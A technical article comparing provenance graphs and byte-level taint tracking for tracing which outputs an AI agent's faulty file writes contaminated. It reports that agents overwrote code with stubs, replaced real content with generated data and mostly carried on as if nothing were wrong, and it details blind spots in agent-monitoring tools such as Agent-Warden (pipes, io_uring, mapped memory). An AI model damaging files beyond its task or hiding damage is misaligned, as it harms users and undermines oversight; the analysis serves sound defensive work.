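# Byte-level taint tracking and process-file provenance graphs: how precisely each shows what an AI agent's writes contaminated

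## What it means for an agent's write to contaminate an output

Data provenance is the history of a piece of data: where it came from, which programs handled it and what they did to it. *A Primer on Provenance*, by Carata, Akoush and colleagues, traces the subject to database research, which aimed to work out when a stored query result needed refreshing because its underlying tables had changed. Researchers later extended the idea to whole operating systems, and security analysts use it to reconstruct break-ins. A newer use is cleaning up after AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a file editor and a command line to carry out tasks on a computer without a person typing each command.

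### Processes, files and the records that connect them

A process is a running program together with its memory. A file is a named sequence of bytes on a disk, and it remains after the process that wrote it ends. Processes access files through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A read call copies bytes from a file into the process's memory, and a write call copies bytes from memory into a file. Other calls start new processes or open network connections.

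An analyst can turn a log of these calls into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network endpoints and whose edges are the logged calls. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the rule for chaining edges in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*. An event from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂ depends causally on an event from u₁ to v₁ at time t₁ when v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂. Forward tracking follows such chains from one node to everything that depends on it, and backward tracking follows them from a suspicious result to its possible causes. A process-file graph is a provenance graph with a single node for each whole process and each whole file.

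Byte-level tracking works at a much finer scale. The software tags individual bytes in memory with their origin and copies a byte's tag whenever an instruction moves that byte or computes something from it.

### The question after an agent's mistake

After an agent has damaged a file, finding which later outputs the write affected is more pressing than tracing where a result came from, the use most people associate with provenance. Carata and colleagues list finding the data invalidated by the discovery of an error among the main uses of provenance.

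*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, writes were the most common harmful operation, at 44%. Some agents overwrote source code with placeholder stubs or replaced real content with generated data. Where the reports gave the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about one in ten found out only later, by which time other programs may have read the altered file. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, since people rarely report damage they have not noticed.

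Correcting a corrupted file is not enough once an agent has read it. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that chose chemical compounds for a heart-safety test, using predictions that silent hardware faults had corrupted. After the agent had read the bad values, replacing the prediction file repaired none of the 39 decisions they had changed, but restoring the agent's earlier state and supplying verified scores repaired all 39. Few agent systems can restore an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, counts 27 that offer any rollback mechanism.

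### A nightly job with three reports

Suppose an agent, asked to tidy a product catalogue, edits one row of prices.csv and changes the price of a lamp from 40 to 400. That night a scheduled job, running as a single process, reads prices.csv, stock.csv and hours.csv, and then writes three reports. The price report gives the average price in each product category and draws only on prices.csv. The stock report draws only on stock.csv, and the hours report only on hours.csv. In the morning someone discovers the mistake and wants to know which reports to withdraw.

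The correct answer is one, the price report. Whether a reader can get that answer from a record of the night's events depends on how detailed the record is and on what "affected" means.

### Three standards of contamination

Under the path standard, a write contaminates an output if a recorded path leads from the write to the output. All three reports then count as contaminated, because the job's process read prices.csv before it wrote any of them, and a log of whole-file reads and writes cannot distinguish between them (the n-by-m problem). A path shows only that the write could have influenced the output. *PROV-DM* (2013), the provenance data model from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, yet nobody would normally say that the painting derives from the unused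 paint. Li and colleagues likewise acknowledge that two events linked by causal dependency in a system log need not have passed any data between them.

The data standard is stricter. It counts an output as contaminated only if it carries data copied or computed from the bytes the agent wrote. The inflated lamp price goes only into one of the averages in the price report, so this standard gives the right answer for the nightly job.

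The difference standard compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let x stand for all the inputs as they would have been without the agent's write, x′ for the inputs with it, and fⱼ for the computation that produces output j. The write contaminates output j if

fⱼ(x′) ≠ fⱼ(x).

Under this standard, too, the price report is the nightly job's only contaminated output. But the data standard and the difference standard agree here only because of the details of the example. With small changes to it, either standard can count an output as contaminated when the other does not.

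Suppose the agent changes the lamp's price from 40.10 to 40.20, and the report prints each price rounded to a whole number. The printed figure comes from the agent's bytes, so the report fails the data standard, but the write did no harm under the difference standard because the figure is 40 either way. Such cases can be common. When Yi and colleagues compared document-search scores from one class of faulty graphics processors with correct scores, the scores differed in 15 of 16 recorded cases, but the same ten documents ranked highest in all 16. An output can also remain valid because it has a second, sound source. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers the repair of agents that have acted on a bad record in their stored memory. It describes a claim that cites both the bad record and an unaffected tool result supporting the same conclusion, so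 the claim is reachable from the fault but still valid.

Suppose the job prints "REVIEW" beside any product that costs more than 100 and "OK" beside the rest. The agent's edit changes the lamp's "OK" to "REVIEW". Both words come from the program's own text, so no byte of the printed word is copied or calculated from the price. The difference standard catches this change, but the data standard, read strictly, does not. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem within agents, where something an agent has read controls its decision to take an action, although none of the content appears in the action. The proposed test replaces the suspect text with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that a search found nothing, to see how the agent behaves without it.

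Even the path standard can miss a real effect. If the agent's edit leaves a stray quotation mark in prices.csv, the nightly job may stop with an error before it writes anything, leaving yesterday's reports in place. No write call connects those reports to the edit, but without the edit, new reports would have replaced them. Goel, Po and colleagues (2005) accept a similar gap in *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*. Their tool, Taser, repairs a computer's files after a break-in or an administrator's mistake. In doing so, it ignores failed operations, although some of them might have succeeded without the intrusion.

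### What "without the write" involves

The difference standard is easy to confuse with a similar definition from database theory. In *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007) say that part of an output depends on part of an input if changing the input part may change the output part. *Provenance Traces* (2008) states this in the forward direction, linking each part of the input to every part of the output that may change with it. Both definitions cover any possible change to the input, whereas the difference standard covers only the change the agent made. The rounded lamp price depends on prices.csv in Cheney and colleagues' sense, because a larger edit than the agent's would have changed the price in the report.

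Cheney and colleagues' main example is a query that averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction. One protein has a mistaken weight of −700, and one average comes out at −338.2. That average depends on the weights that went into it and on the identifier fields that the query compares to match rows, even though no identifier appears in the result. It does not depend on the proteins' names. They also prove that no algorithm can always find the smallest correct set of such dependencies, so any general tool must use an approximation that sometimes includes extra dependencies.

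Comparing two actual runs avoids that obstacle, but the runs can also differ by chance. Programs print timestamps and draw random numbers, and language models can respond differently to identical requests. Yi and colleagues tested an agent that checks scientific claims. The sentences it cited differed in 8 of 382 comparisons between two runs on the same healthy data, and in 5 between a healthy run and a corrupted one. A single difference between two runs is therefore weak evidence that the write caused it, unless the investigator has controlled everything else that varies.

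The difference standard is still the natural target for someone who wants to undo an agent's changes. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) adopts it as the goal of a recovery system called Retro, which tries to produce the state the computer would have had without the attack. The data standard suits other purposes. A company that must find every copy of some licensed code, an example from Carata and colleagues, needs to know where the code went, whether or not it altered anyone's results. The path standard mostly serves as a quickly computed outer limit on where to look, and that limit holds only as far as the log is complete.

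### Measuring the errors and what they cost

Let C be the set of outputs that a write really contaminated, under whichever standard the investigator has chosen, and let F be the set of outputs that the record flags. Then

precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated outputs that the record flags. In the nightly job, C contains only the price report. Flagging all three reports gives a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. Flagging only the stock report gives zero for both. If the record flags nothing, F is empty, so recall is zero and precision is undefined.

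The same comparison applies to individual links. Let D be the set of input–output pairs in which the input really influenced the output, and R the set of pairs that the record connects. Then

false dependencies = R \ D (recorded but not real)

missed dependencies = D \ R (real but not recorded)

A recorded link from prices.csv to the stock report is a false dependency, and a missing link from prices.csv to the price report is a missed one. One wrong link can cause many errors in the answer or none. A false link from stock.csv to the hours report doesn't affect an answer about prices.csv, but a false link to a file that fifty other programs read may implicate all their outputs. One lost event can hide just as many affected outputs. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), which is about recording a system's activity from start-up to shutdown, warns that missing events can conceal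 an important flow and that wrong ones can implicate a harmless process.

When people use the record to undo changes, they discard good work if an output is falsely flagged and leave bad data in place if one is missed. Goel and colleagues counted both kinds of error for Taser. In one test, an intruder guessed the password of a guest account on a photo-gallery site and uploaded pictures. The correct repair took 39 recovery actions. Restoring the whole machine a day later to a snapshot from just before the attack would also have reverted 1,366 legitimate changes, giving a recall of 1 and a precision of 39/1,405, or just under 3%. In another test, an intruder deleted records from a database, and the correct repair took three actions. Taser's most permissive rules, which do not treat reading a contaminated file as a source of contamination, reverted nothing legitimate but missed two of the three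 actions, giving a recall of 1/3.

Kim recounts that in 2011 the administrators of kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel, noticed a break-in after 17 days. They reinstalled every suspect server and restored the last backup from before the attack, losing all the data added since that backup.

The second kind of harm can grow with time, because the next program may read whatever the repair left behind. Wang and colleagues saw this in their tests on agent memory. Their targeted repair kept every sound memory and produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a broader method in which a language model judged what to repair. But when the agent later used the repaired memory, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6% after the targeted repair, compared with 12.1% after the broader one.

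## Graphs that treat each process and file as a single node

A process-file graph needs no changes to the programs it covers, because software attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system, can log their system calls. The log does not show what a process does with data in memory, which causes many of the graph's errors.

### From system calls to edges

King and Chen (2005), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, describe how to turn such a log into a graph. Their tool, BackTracker, traces a break-in from a suspicious file or process back to the point where the intruder got in. A write call adds an edge from the process to the file, and a read call adds one from the file to the process. Running a program adds an edge from the program's file to the process that runs it. When a process creates a child, the graph gets an edge from parent to child, because the child starts with data from the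 parent's memory. Each edge also has a timestamp.

BackTracker identifies a file by its inode number, an internal number that stays the same when someone renames the file, and treats file names as separate objects. A record of file contents alone would not show an intruder swapping the names of the current and backup password files, because the swap changes what other programs will read without writing to either file.

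King and Chen deliberately left out some kinds of dependency, such as when a process only checks that a file exists or reads a directory. If reading a directory counted, a process that lists the temporary directory /tmp would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. They concentrated on events that give an intruder a lot of control over what happens next, such as changing a file's contents or starting a process.

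### What a write could have reached

A process's output can depend only on what the process read before writing it. A process that reads a file at time 10 does not depend on anything written to that file later. This rule applies the condition t₁ < t₂ that Li and colleagues place on chains of edges.

BackTracker applies the rule in backward tracking. King, Mao and colleagues (2005), in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, use the same log for forward tracking. For an agent's write, a forward query works like this:

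1. Put the altered file in the result, with the time of the write beside it.
2. Read the log forward from that time.
3. If an event starts from an object already in the result, and happens after the time beside that object, add the event's destination with the event's own time. An object that is already there keeps its earlier time.
4. At the end of the log, list every file in the result.

For the nightly job, the query goes through the log as follows.

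| Time | Logged event | Edge | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent writes prices.csv | agent → prices.csv | starts with prices.csv |
| 2 | Job reads prices.csv | prices.csv → job | adds the job |
| 3 | Job reads stock.csv | stock.csv → job | none |
| 4 | Job reads hours.csv | hours.csv → job | none |
| 5 | Job writes the price report | job → price report | adds the price report |
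| 6 | Job writes the stock report | job → stock report | adds the stock report |
| 7 | Job writes the hours report | job → hours report | adds the hours report |

The query flags all three reports, although only one is contaminated, and the ordering rule removes none of them.

Some systems enforce the rule through the graph's structure instead of by checking times. A process that both reads and writes a file would otherwise form a loop, with each depending on the other. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* describes the usual remedy of adding a new version of an object to the graph when information flows into it, so that every edge points back to an earlier state. Versions preserve the order of events but do not separate a process's inputs, since each version also depends on the one before it.

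A graph that merges repeated events can lose the order of events. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents a recorder for AI agents that can store seventeen openings of a file as one edge with a count of seventeen. Wong and Chen warn that a path in such a graph does not by itself establish that information flowed in that order. If a process writes a report at time 5 and first opens prices.csv at time 9, the merged graph contains a path from the prices to the report, even though the prices could not have influenced the report.

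### Nine recorded derivations, three real ones

The six read and write edges of the nightly job imply nine derivations, one from each input to each report. Three are real (prices to price report, stock to stock report, hours to hours report) and six are false. Carata and colleagues describe the general case, the n-by-m problem. When a program reads n files and writes m files, the graph has to link every output to every input.

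The size of the problem is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a process reads n files before it writes anything, then writes m files, each of which uses exactly one input. The graph records nm derivations, and m of them are real, so

false share = (nm − m) / nm = 1 − 1/n.

The number of outputs cancels out, so the false share is 2/3 for the nightly job and 1 − 1/200, or 99.5%, for a process that has read 200 files. If each output uses k of the n inputs instead of one, the false share is 1 − k/n, which is still 90% when each output draws on 20 of the 200 files. These figures are calculated from the assumptions; measuring the false share would require comparison with a finer record of the same run.

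Alternating reads and writes removes only some of the false derivations. Suppose the process reads one file, writes the matching output, then moves on to the next pair. The ordering rule limits the first output to one input, the second to two, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 recorded derivations, of which n are real. The false share is 1 − 2/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for three files but 99% for 200. The number of outputs falsely flagged after a particular write depends on where the altered file comes in the sequence. If the nightly job worked this way and handled prices.csv last, the forward query would correctly flag only the price report. If it handled prices.csv first, the query would flag all three reports.

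Reading 200 files is not unusual for a program written in an interpreted language. Carata and colleagues describe a short Python script that copies one file to another. The interpreter first loads its modules from disk, so the graph links the copy to all of them as well as to the original. They treat these links as noise, which is fair for tracing where the copy came from. But if an agent had edited one of the modules and the altered code ran, the output could easily have changed. The formula suits inputs that feed separate outputs, but it overstates the error for code and settings that affect everything a program does.

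The problem gets worse the longer a process runs. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across company networks, uses the common term "dependency explosion" for the result of counting every input to a long-running process as a cause of all its later outputs. King and colleagues note that a network service that handles a series of requests in one process will appear to depend on every request it has received. Many services create a new process for each request or for a few at a time, which limits the problem, and later researchers have tried to get the same effect by dividing one process into execution units.

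Investigators can also filter the graph. King and Chen analysed a real break-in on a machine they had set up to attract attackers. The day's log contained 155,344 objects, and the backward graph from the suspicious file had 5,281. Hiding files that no process had written during the period cut this to 575, and the full set of filters left 24. Hiding unwritten files, which removed the most objects, cannot shrink a forward graph, because a file enters one only when some process writes it.

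The remaining filters are riskier. King and Chen also ignored certain busy files, such as .bash_history. The bash shell commonly saves its past commands to this file on exit and reads them when it starts, so everything a shell does appears to depend on every earlier shell. These dependencies are real, as King and Chen acknowledge, so ignoring such a file can remove an important link.

### Agent-Warden

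*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) applies the process-file graph to AI agents. The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever chosen events occur. It gives each process and file one bit, which is 1 if its history leads back to the agent and 0 otherwise. It updates these bits as events happen and sends the edges to a separate program that builds the graph.

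Keeping marks up to date avoids a search later. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* cites an earlier system that searched the graph before each network transmission. The searches took more than 21 milliseconds even on a relatively small graph held in memory, and the time rose in proportion to the graph's size. Checking a mark takes the same short time however long the history is. But a single bit cannot distinguish one of the agent's writes from another. A file descended from the agent's bad price edit and a file descended from its harmless notes both carry a 1, and telling them apart requires going back to the graph.

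Four rules move the marks:

- **Process creation.** A new process inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a different program.
- **Writing.** When a marked process successfully writes to a regular file, the file gains the mark. The mark belongs to the inode, so it survives renaming.
- **Reading.** When an unmarked process successfully reads data from a marked file, the process gains the mark.
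- **Exit.** When a marked child process ends, its parent gains the mark.

The exit rule is a deliberate overestimate. Cui and colleagues included it to keep short-lived helper processes connected to the work they were part of, and they state that it does not imply any data transfer.

A single equation covers all four rules:

τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ C⁽ᵗ⁾)

Here τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is a row of bits, one for each process and file, at step t. C⁽ᵗ⁾ is a table of zeros except for a single 1, which marks the origin and destination of the event at that step. The symbol ⊗ stands for matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or", applied to each bit separately. Since C⁽ᵗ⁾ contains only one 1, an event from u to v changes at most one bit:

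τᵥ becomes τᵥ ∨ τᵤ.

After the update, v has the mark if it already had it or if u did. The software performs only this update and doesn't multiply matrices. Updates run in the order of the events, which enforces the ordering rule, so a process that writes a file before it reads anything marked does not mark that file. For the nightly job, this method marks all three reports, as the forward query did.

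The equation also cannot change a 1 back to a 0. If a person corrects the lamp's price in prices.csv and saves the change to the same file, the file stays marked, and the reports that the next night's job produces from the correct data will be marked too.

The main test followed a mark through a file to a program outside the agent's control. The agent started a script that wrote a temporary configuration file and then renamed it. A monitoring script with no connection to the agent later ran the cat command to read the renamed file. The mark passed from the agent's script to the file, stayed on the file after the renaming, and passed to cat when it read the file and to the monitoring script when cat exited. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by the agent application, did not record the monitoring script's part. Cui and colleagues tested two ways of storing the marks on two types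 of computer, with 30 runs of each combination, and the full chain appeared in every run. In a separate stress test that repeatedly created processes and read, wrote and renamed files, Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time.

The 30 of 30 result is good evidence that the software follows its rules reliably, but little evidence that it is accurate. The agent carried out a scripted payload designed to produce a known chain, and the expected graph was based on Agent-Warden's rules, including the exit rule. Cui and colleagues did not measure how many of the recorded links were false dependencies, either in this test or in ordinary use.

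*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that partly solves the problem of the single bit. It gives each independent prompt sent to the language model a new numbered label, so an investigator can trace a file to the request behind it. These labels also travel over network connections. But a process picks up a file's label by opening the file, even if it reads none of the contents. Bao and colleagues say they have not quantified their false-positive and false-negative rates, so neither system comes with an estimate of how often it would lead an investigator to the wrong file.

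### How far one mark can spread

The following examples, worked out by hand from Agent-Warden's published rules, give some idea of where the false dependencies would come from. Cui and colleagues did not report them as results.

If someone opens prices.csv on Monday in a text editor that stays open all week, the reading rule marks the editor. From then on, the writing rule marks every file the editor saves, and the creation rule marks every program it starts. If the person saves 50 other files by Friday and only one uses the prices, 49 of the 50 marks are false. Any program that reads one of those 49 files also gains the mark and passes it on in the same way.

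The exit rule can spread marks even without a shared file. It changes no marks within the agent's own family of processes, because each child inherited its mark from a parent that was already marked. It matters only when the parent is outside that family, as with the nightly job. A scheduler such as cron, which runs continuously in the background, starts the job. The job reads prices.csv, gains the mark and later exits, which marks its parent. If there is a shell in between, the shell then exits and marks the scheduler. Every job the scheduler starts after that inherits the mark. Even a job that only compresses old log files and never reads prices.csv would mark every file it writes.

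Something similar can happen with systemd, the program that starts and supervises background services on many Linux systems. When a process ends before its child does, Linux hands the child to another process, which may be systemd. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule may then connect the child to systemd instead of the process that started it, and they leave this case for later work. An agent could easily cause it by launching a test server in the background and closing the shell that launched it. When the server stops, systemd gains the mark, and so does every service it later starts or restarts. On those services, the mark shows little more than that they started after the test server stopped. Services already running stay unmarked until they read a marked file. Exempting systemd would prevent this and would probably miss little contamination, since systemd seldom uses what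 its children produce.

### Flows the graph misses or can only guess at

Besides adding false links, the graph can miss real ones, because data can move between programs without a read or write call on a regular file.

Pipes, which carry one program's output directly into another, are used constantly on the command line. BackTracker treats a pipe as a kind of file and so records the flow, but Agent-Warden does not yet cover pipes. For example, a script unconnected with the agent might use cat to read prices.csv, pipe the text into a sorting program and save the result as sorted.csv. Under Agent-Warden's rules, cat gains the mark, but the sorting program, which is normally already running by then, does not. Agent-Warden therefore misses the dependency and leaves sorted.csv unmarked, although it contains the agent's wrong price. When cat exits, the script gains the mark, and so do the files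 it writes afterwards, whether or not they have anything to do with prices, which can create false dependencies.

A program can also map a file into its memory, which lets it read and change the contents with ordinary machine instructions. Setting up the mapping requires a system call, but each later access does not. Two processes that share a region of memory can exchange data in the same way. Agent-Warden does not detect either kind of flow. BackTracker treats a mapped file and its process as able to affect each other for as long as the process lives, in whichever directions the access permissions allow. It treats processes that share memory as dependent on each other from the time the sharing begins until one of them exits or loads a new program. These conservative assumptions avoid missing real flows but create more false dependencies.

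A newer Linux facility, io_uring, lets a program put file and network requests in a queue it shares with the kernel, which carries them out without a separate system call for each one. The kernel's audit log had relied on system calls to trigger its records, so io_uring left a gap in the log. Developers discussed the gap on the linux-audit mailing list in 2021. Later that year, Paul Moore posted a patch there that gave io_uring operations their own type of record, with a setting to skip the record for individual operations. Agent-Warden does not cover io_uring.

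Marks can also miss changes that an agent makes by renaming files. Suppose the agent replaces prices.csv by giving its name to last month's price list, which a person wrote. The agent has not written to that older file, so the file has no mark, and the nightly job that computes averages from its outdated prices doesn't gain one. Agent-Warden records the renaming as an edge, so an investigator could find it in the graph, but the marks would not show that anything was wrong.

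Agent-Warden can also lose marks. It keeps a file's mark only while the kernel keeps its own entry for that file in memory, so a restart or a severe memory shortage erases it. In the published test, an independent process read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished. A nightly job may run many hours later, and if the mark is gone by then, Agent-Warden would treat prices.csv as if the agent had never touched it.

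Recording at a different point in the kernel closes some of these gaps. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which records at the points where Linux security modules check whether to allow an access. Different system calls that do the same thing pass through the same checkpoint, so CamFlow does not need a separate rule for each. Many io_uring operations also pass through these checkpoints, as the mailing-list discussion pointed out. CamFlow also covers pipes, network packets and changes to a file's attributes. For shared memory and mapped files, it assumes that anything flowing into or out of a process also flows into or out of the memory that process shares.

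CamFlow can still miss some information flows. Pasquier and colleagues report that other researchers found flows the security checkpoints did not capture, which led to a patch that newer versions of CamFlow use. Pasquier and colleagues did not try to prove that the resulting record is complete. Users can also set CamFlow to record less to save space, which makes the record deliberately incomplete. Tracing an agent's write forward requires every flow out of the altered file and every flow onward from there, so a filter that drops any of those can make the trace miss a contaminated output.

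Fuller capture does not solve the n-by-m problem either. Pasquier and colleagues explain that an operating-system-level record shows only that each output depends on all the inputs read so far. CamFlow would therefore flag all three nightly job reports unless the job itself supplied a record of which input it used for each.

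## Following individual bytes through memory

Byte-level tracking shows what happens to data inside a process, which a process-file graph cannot do. It works on existing programs without changes to their code. Security researchers, who often call it taint analysis, have mostly used it to detect attacks and data leaks.

### The four parts of a tracker

*Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Stamatogiannakis, Groth and Bos, 2014) lists four elements that define a taint tracker. The tag type determines what a byte's tag can record, from a single bit to a list of positions in files. Sources are the points where the tracker first attaches tags, such as a read call on a chosen file. Sinks are where it checks or logs them, such as a write call. Propagation rules determine how each machine instruction changes the tags between source and sink.

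The tracker keeps the tags in shadow memory, a separate area with an entry for each byte of the program's real memory. To trace an agent's write, an investigator would treat reads of the altered file as the source and writes to all other files as the sinks.

### Rules for copying, arithmetic and lookups

*PROV2R*, by Stamatogiannakis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, gives a compact notation for the rules. The PROV2R system records a whole computer's run and tracks bytes during a later replay. M[x] is the byte at memory address x, T[x] is the set of tags for that byte in shadow memory, and F[x] is the byte at position x in the input file. ⊕ stands for any arithmetic operation. The program makes the change on the left of ⟹, and the tracker responds with the change on the right.

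Reading from a file: M[x] ← F[y] ⟹ T[x] ← {y}

Copying: M[x] ← M[y] ⟹ T[x] ← T[y]

Arithmetic: M[x] ← M[y₁] ⊕ M[y₂] ⟹ T[x] ← T[y₁] ∪ T[y₂]

Pointer dereference (optional): M[x] ← M[M[y]] ⟹ T[x] ← T[y] ∪ T[M[y]]

The paper prints the last term as T[T[y]], evidently a slip, because T[y] is a set of tags and not an address.

A copy replaces the destination's tags, so a byte loses its tags when the program overwrites it with untagged data, such as a fixed value in the program's own code. The pointer rule applies when a program uses one value to find another, for example by using a number as a position in a table. Without the rule, the tracker treats the lookup as an ordinary copy and takes only the tags of the byte it finds. The rule adds the tags of the number that chose the position. Researchers disagree about whether to turn the rule on, because it catches some real influence but can spread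 tags very widely.

When the program writes M[y] to position x of an output file F′, the tracker logs that F′[x] derives from F[z] for every z in T[y].

The table below shows a short sequence of operations on an input file that begins with the bytes 40 and 20. Each cell gives the byte in real memory followed by its tags in shadow memory, with ∅ for no tags. The program also has its own table, with the untagged letter B at address 60.

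| Step | Operation | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read F[0] into 100 | 40 {0} | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ |
| 2 | Read F[1] into 101 | 40 {0} | 20 {1} | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ |
| 3 | Copy 100 to 102 | 40 {0} | 20 {1} | 40 {0} | 0 ∅ | 0 ∅ |
| 4 | Add 101 and 102, store in 103 | 40 {0} | 20 {1} | 40 {0} | 60 {0, 1} | 0 ∅ |
| 5 | Store the constant 7 in 100 | 7 ∅ | 20 {1} | 40 {0} | 60 {0, 1} | 0 ∅ |
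| 6 | Use the value in 103 as an address, store the byte found there in 104 | 7 ∅ | 20 {1} | 40 {0} | 60 {0, 1} | B ∅ |

If the program now writes the byte at 103 to a file, the log links it to both input bytes. If it writes the byte at 100, the log links it to neither, although that address held an input byte until step 5. With the pointer rule turned on, the last cell would be B {0, 1}, because the two input bytes together determined which letter the program fetched.

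Real processors need more careful rules. Clause, Li and Orso discuss several cases in *Dytan*, their paper on a general-purpose tracker. Programs often clear a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, by combining its value with itself in an operation that always gives zero. The arithmetic rule would leave the old tags on that zero, so Dytan removes them. Another instruction puts a value on the stack, a region of memory for temporary data, and also updates the register that holds the stack's current address. The address always changes by the same amount, so Dytan gives the value's tags to the stack and not to the register.

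Byte-level trackers can lose tags when arithmetic carries from one byte to the next. Adding 200 and 100 gives 300, which a computer stores as a low byte of 44 and a high byte of 1 (1 × 256 + 44), with the 1 carried from the low bytes. Galea and Kroening (2020) point out in *The Taint Rabbit* that the widely used tracker libdft combines tags one byte position at a time, even for addition, so the high byte gets no tags from the low bytes. Their own tracker gives every byte of the sum all the tags from both numbers. It tracks tags by position only for operations such as copying, where bytes in different positions cannot affect each other.

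### How libdft runs the tag operations

*libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues, 2012) describes a library that runs under Pin, Intel's tool for modifying programs as they run. Before a stretch of code runs for the first time, libdft examines each instruction and chooses a short routine that makes the matching change to the tags. Pin compiles the original instructions and the tag routines together and keeps the result in a code cache. The program then runs only from that cache, so each tag routine runs every time its instruction does, without libdft examining the code again.

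Following the rules above, the routines combine tags for arithmetic and logical instructions, copy them for transfers, and clear them for some instructions with untagged results. Another 45 routines cover awkward cases, such as an instruction that swaps two values. By default, libdft also clears the tags on any data that the operating system delivers through a system call. A developer who builds a tool on libdft chooses which calls should attach tags instead.

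The simplest version of libdft's shadow memory stores a one-bit tag for each byte of memory. The tag for address a is bit (a mod 8) of byte ⌊a/8⌋ in a single table. The table takes 384 MB for the 3 GB of memory available to a process on 32-bit Linux. The same layout can't be used on a 64-bit system because it would need 32 TB.

The other version uses a whole byte for each tag, which provides eight independent bits. Whenever the program obtains memory, libdft sets aside an equally large area for tags. A small table called STAB records the distance from each 4 KB page of memory to its tags, so

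tag address = a + STAB[⌊a/4096⌋].

Read-only pages can all share one empty page of tags, because the program cannot change their contents. When two processes under libdft share memory, they also share the tags for it, so libdft can follow data that passes between them through that memory, which Agent-Warden misses.

The short routines are important for speed because Pin can place a routine directly among the program's instructions only if it has no branches and is no longer than about 20 instructions. Otherwise, Pin has to make a function call, which takes extra work each time. A single "or" operation combines two tags of one bit or one byte, but merging two sets of file positions takes branches and function calls. Galea and Kroening checked Pin's logs for DataTracker, which extends libdft with such sets, and confirmed that Pin no longer placed DataTracker's routines directly in the code.

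### Tag types and the memory they need

The following figures are calculated for a process with 1 GB of memory. The figure for file-and-offset pairs assumes that every byte has a tag and leaves out the space needed to organise the sets.

| Tag type | Tag size per byte | Shadow memory | What it shows about an output byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1/8 byte | 128 MB | Whether anything from the source went into it |
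| Bitset of 8 files | 1 byte | 1 GB | Which of the 8 files went into it |
| Bitset of 200 files | 25 bytes | 25 GB | Which of the 200 files went into it |
| Set of k file-and-offset pairs | 8k bytes | 8k GB | Which positions in which files went into it |

A tracker that attaches one bit to everything in prices.csv can show which nightly reports contain data from that file. If stock.csv uses the same bit, the investigator cannot tell the two sources apart. A bitset with one bit per file separates them, but it cannot distinguish the lamp's row from the others. Both tag types would flag a report that used only the prices of chairs, even though the agent never touched those prices. Tagging each byte with a file-and-offset pair would avoid this false positive.

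Tagging only the bytes that the agent changed takes fewer resources. *file_taint*, the documentation for a plugin that PROV2R uses to attach tags, describes settings for the first and last positions to tag, so the investigator has to know which positions were altered before tracking begins. The plugin also stops after a million labels by default, or roughly 1 MB of the file, so an edit near the end of a larger file would get no tag unless the user changed the settings.

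Tagging each byte of memory with a bitset that has one bit for each position in a file quickly takes too much space. For a 1 MB file, each tag would take 128 KB, and a fully tagged 1 GB process would need 128 TB of tags. Galea and Kroening instead give each byte a 32-bit word that either holds a small tag or points to a larger structure. These words take up 4 GB for 1 GB of tagged memory, and the larger structures take additional space.

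Actual trackers can use more than these minimums. PROV2R runs on PANDA, a platform for recording and replaying a whole virtual machine, and PANDA's tracking plugin, taint2, reserves 16 bytes of shadow memory for each byte of the machine's memory. In *taint segmentation fault*, a message to PANDA's mailing list, Li (2015) reported a crash after the plugin failed to reserve 8 GB for a 512 MB virtual machine on a computer with about 7 GB of memory. But reserved memory is not always used. When one of PANDA's developers replayed Li's recording, total memory use rose from 0.96 GB just before tracking began to 5.58 GB about 200 million instructions later. A later message to the list, *A TCG-based taint plugin for Panda*, offers an alternative that uses much less memory than taint2 unless the user tags a lot of data.

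Clause and colleagues measured a memory overhead of about 240 times when Dytan tracked the compression program gzip. Dytan gives each tagged byte its own bitset and also keeps maps of the program's possible branches in memory, so the ratio may be lower for a program that uses more memory.

### From taint tracking to provenance in DataTracker

DataTracker, the subject of *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, uses a modified version of libdft to record provenance. Each tag is a set of 64-bit pairs, with half of each pair identifying a file and the other half giving a position in it. When a read call delivers n bytes from a file into memory starting at address buf, DataTracker sets

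tags[buf + i] ← ⟨file : offset + i⟩ for 0 ≤ i < n.

The operating system reuses the numbers it gives to open files, so DataTracker assigns its own numbers and never reuses them during a run. Data therefore keeps the correct label even after the program closes the file it came from.

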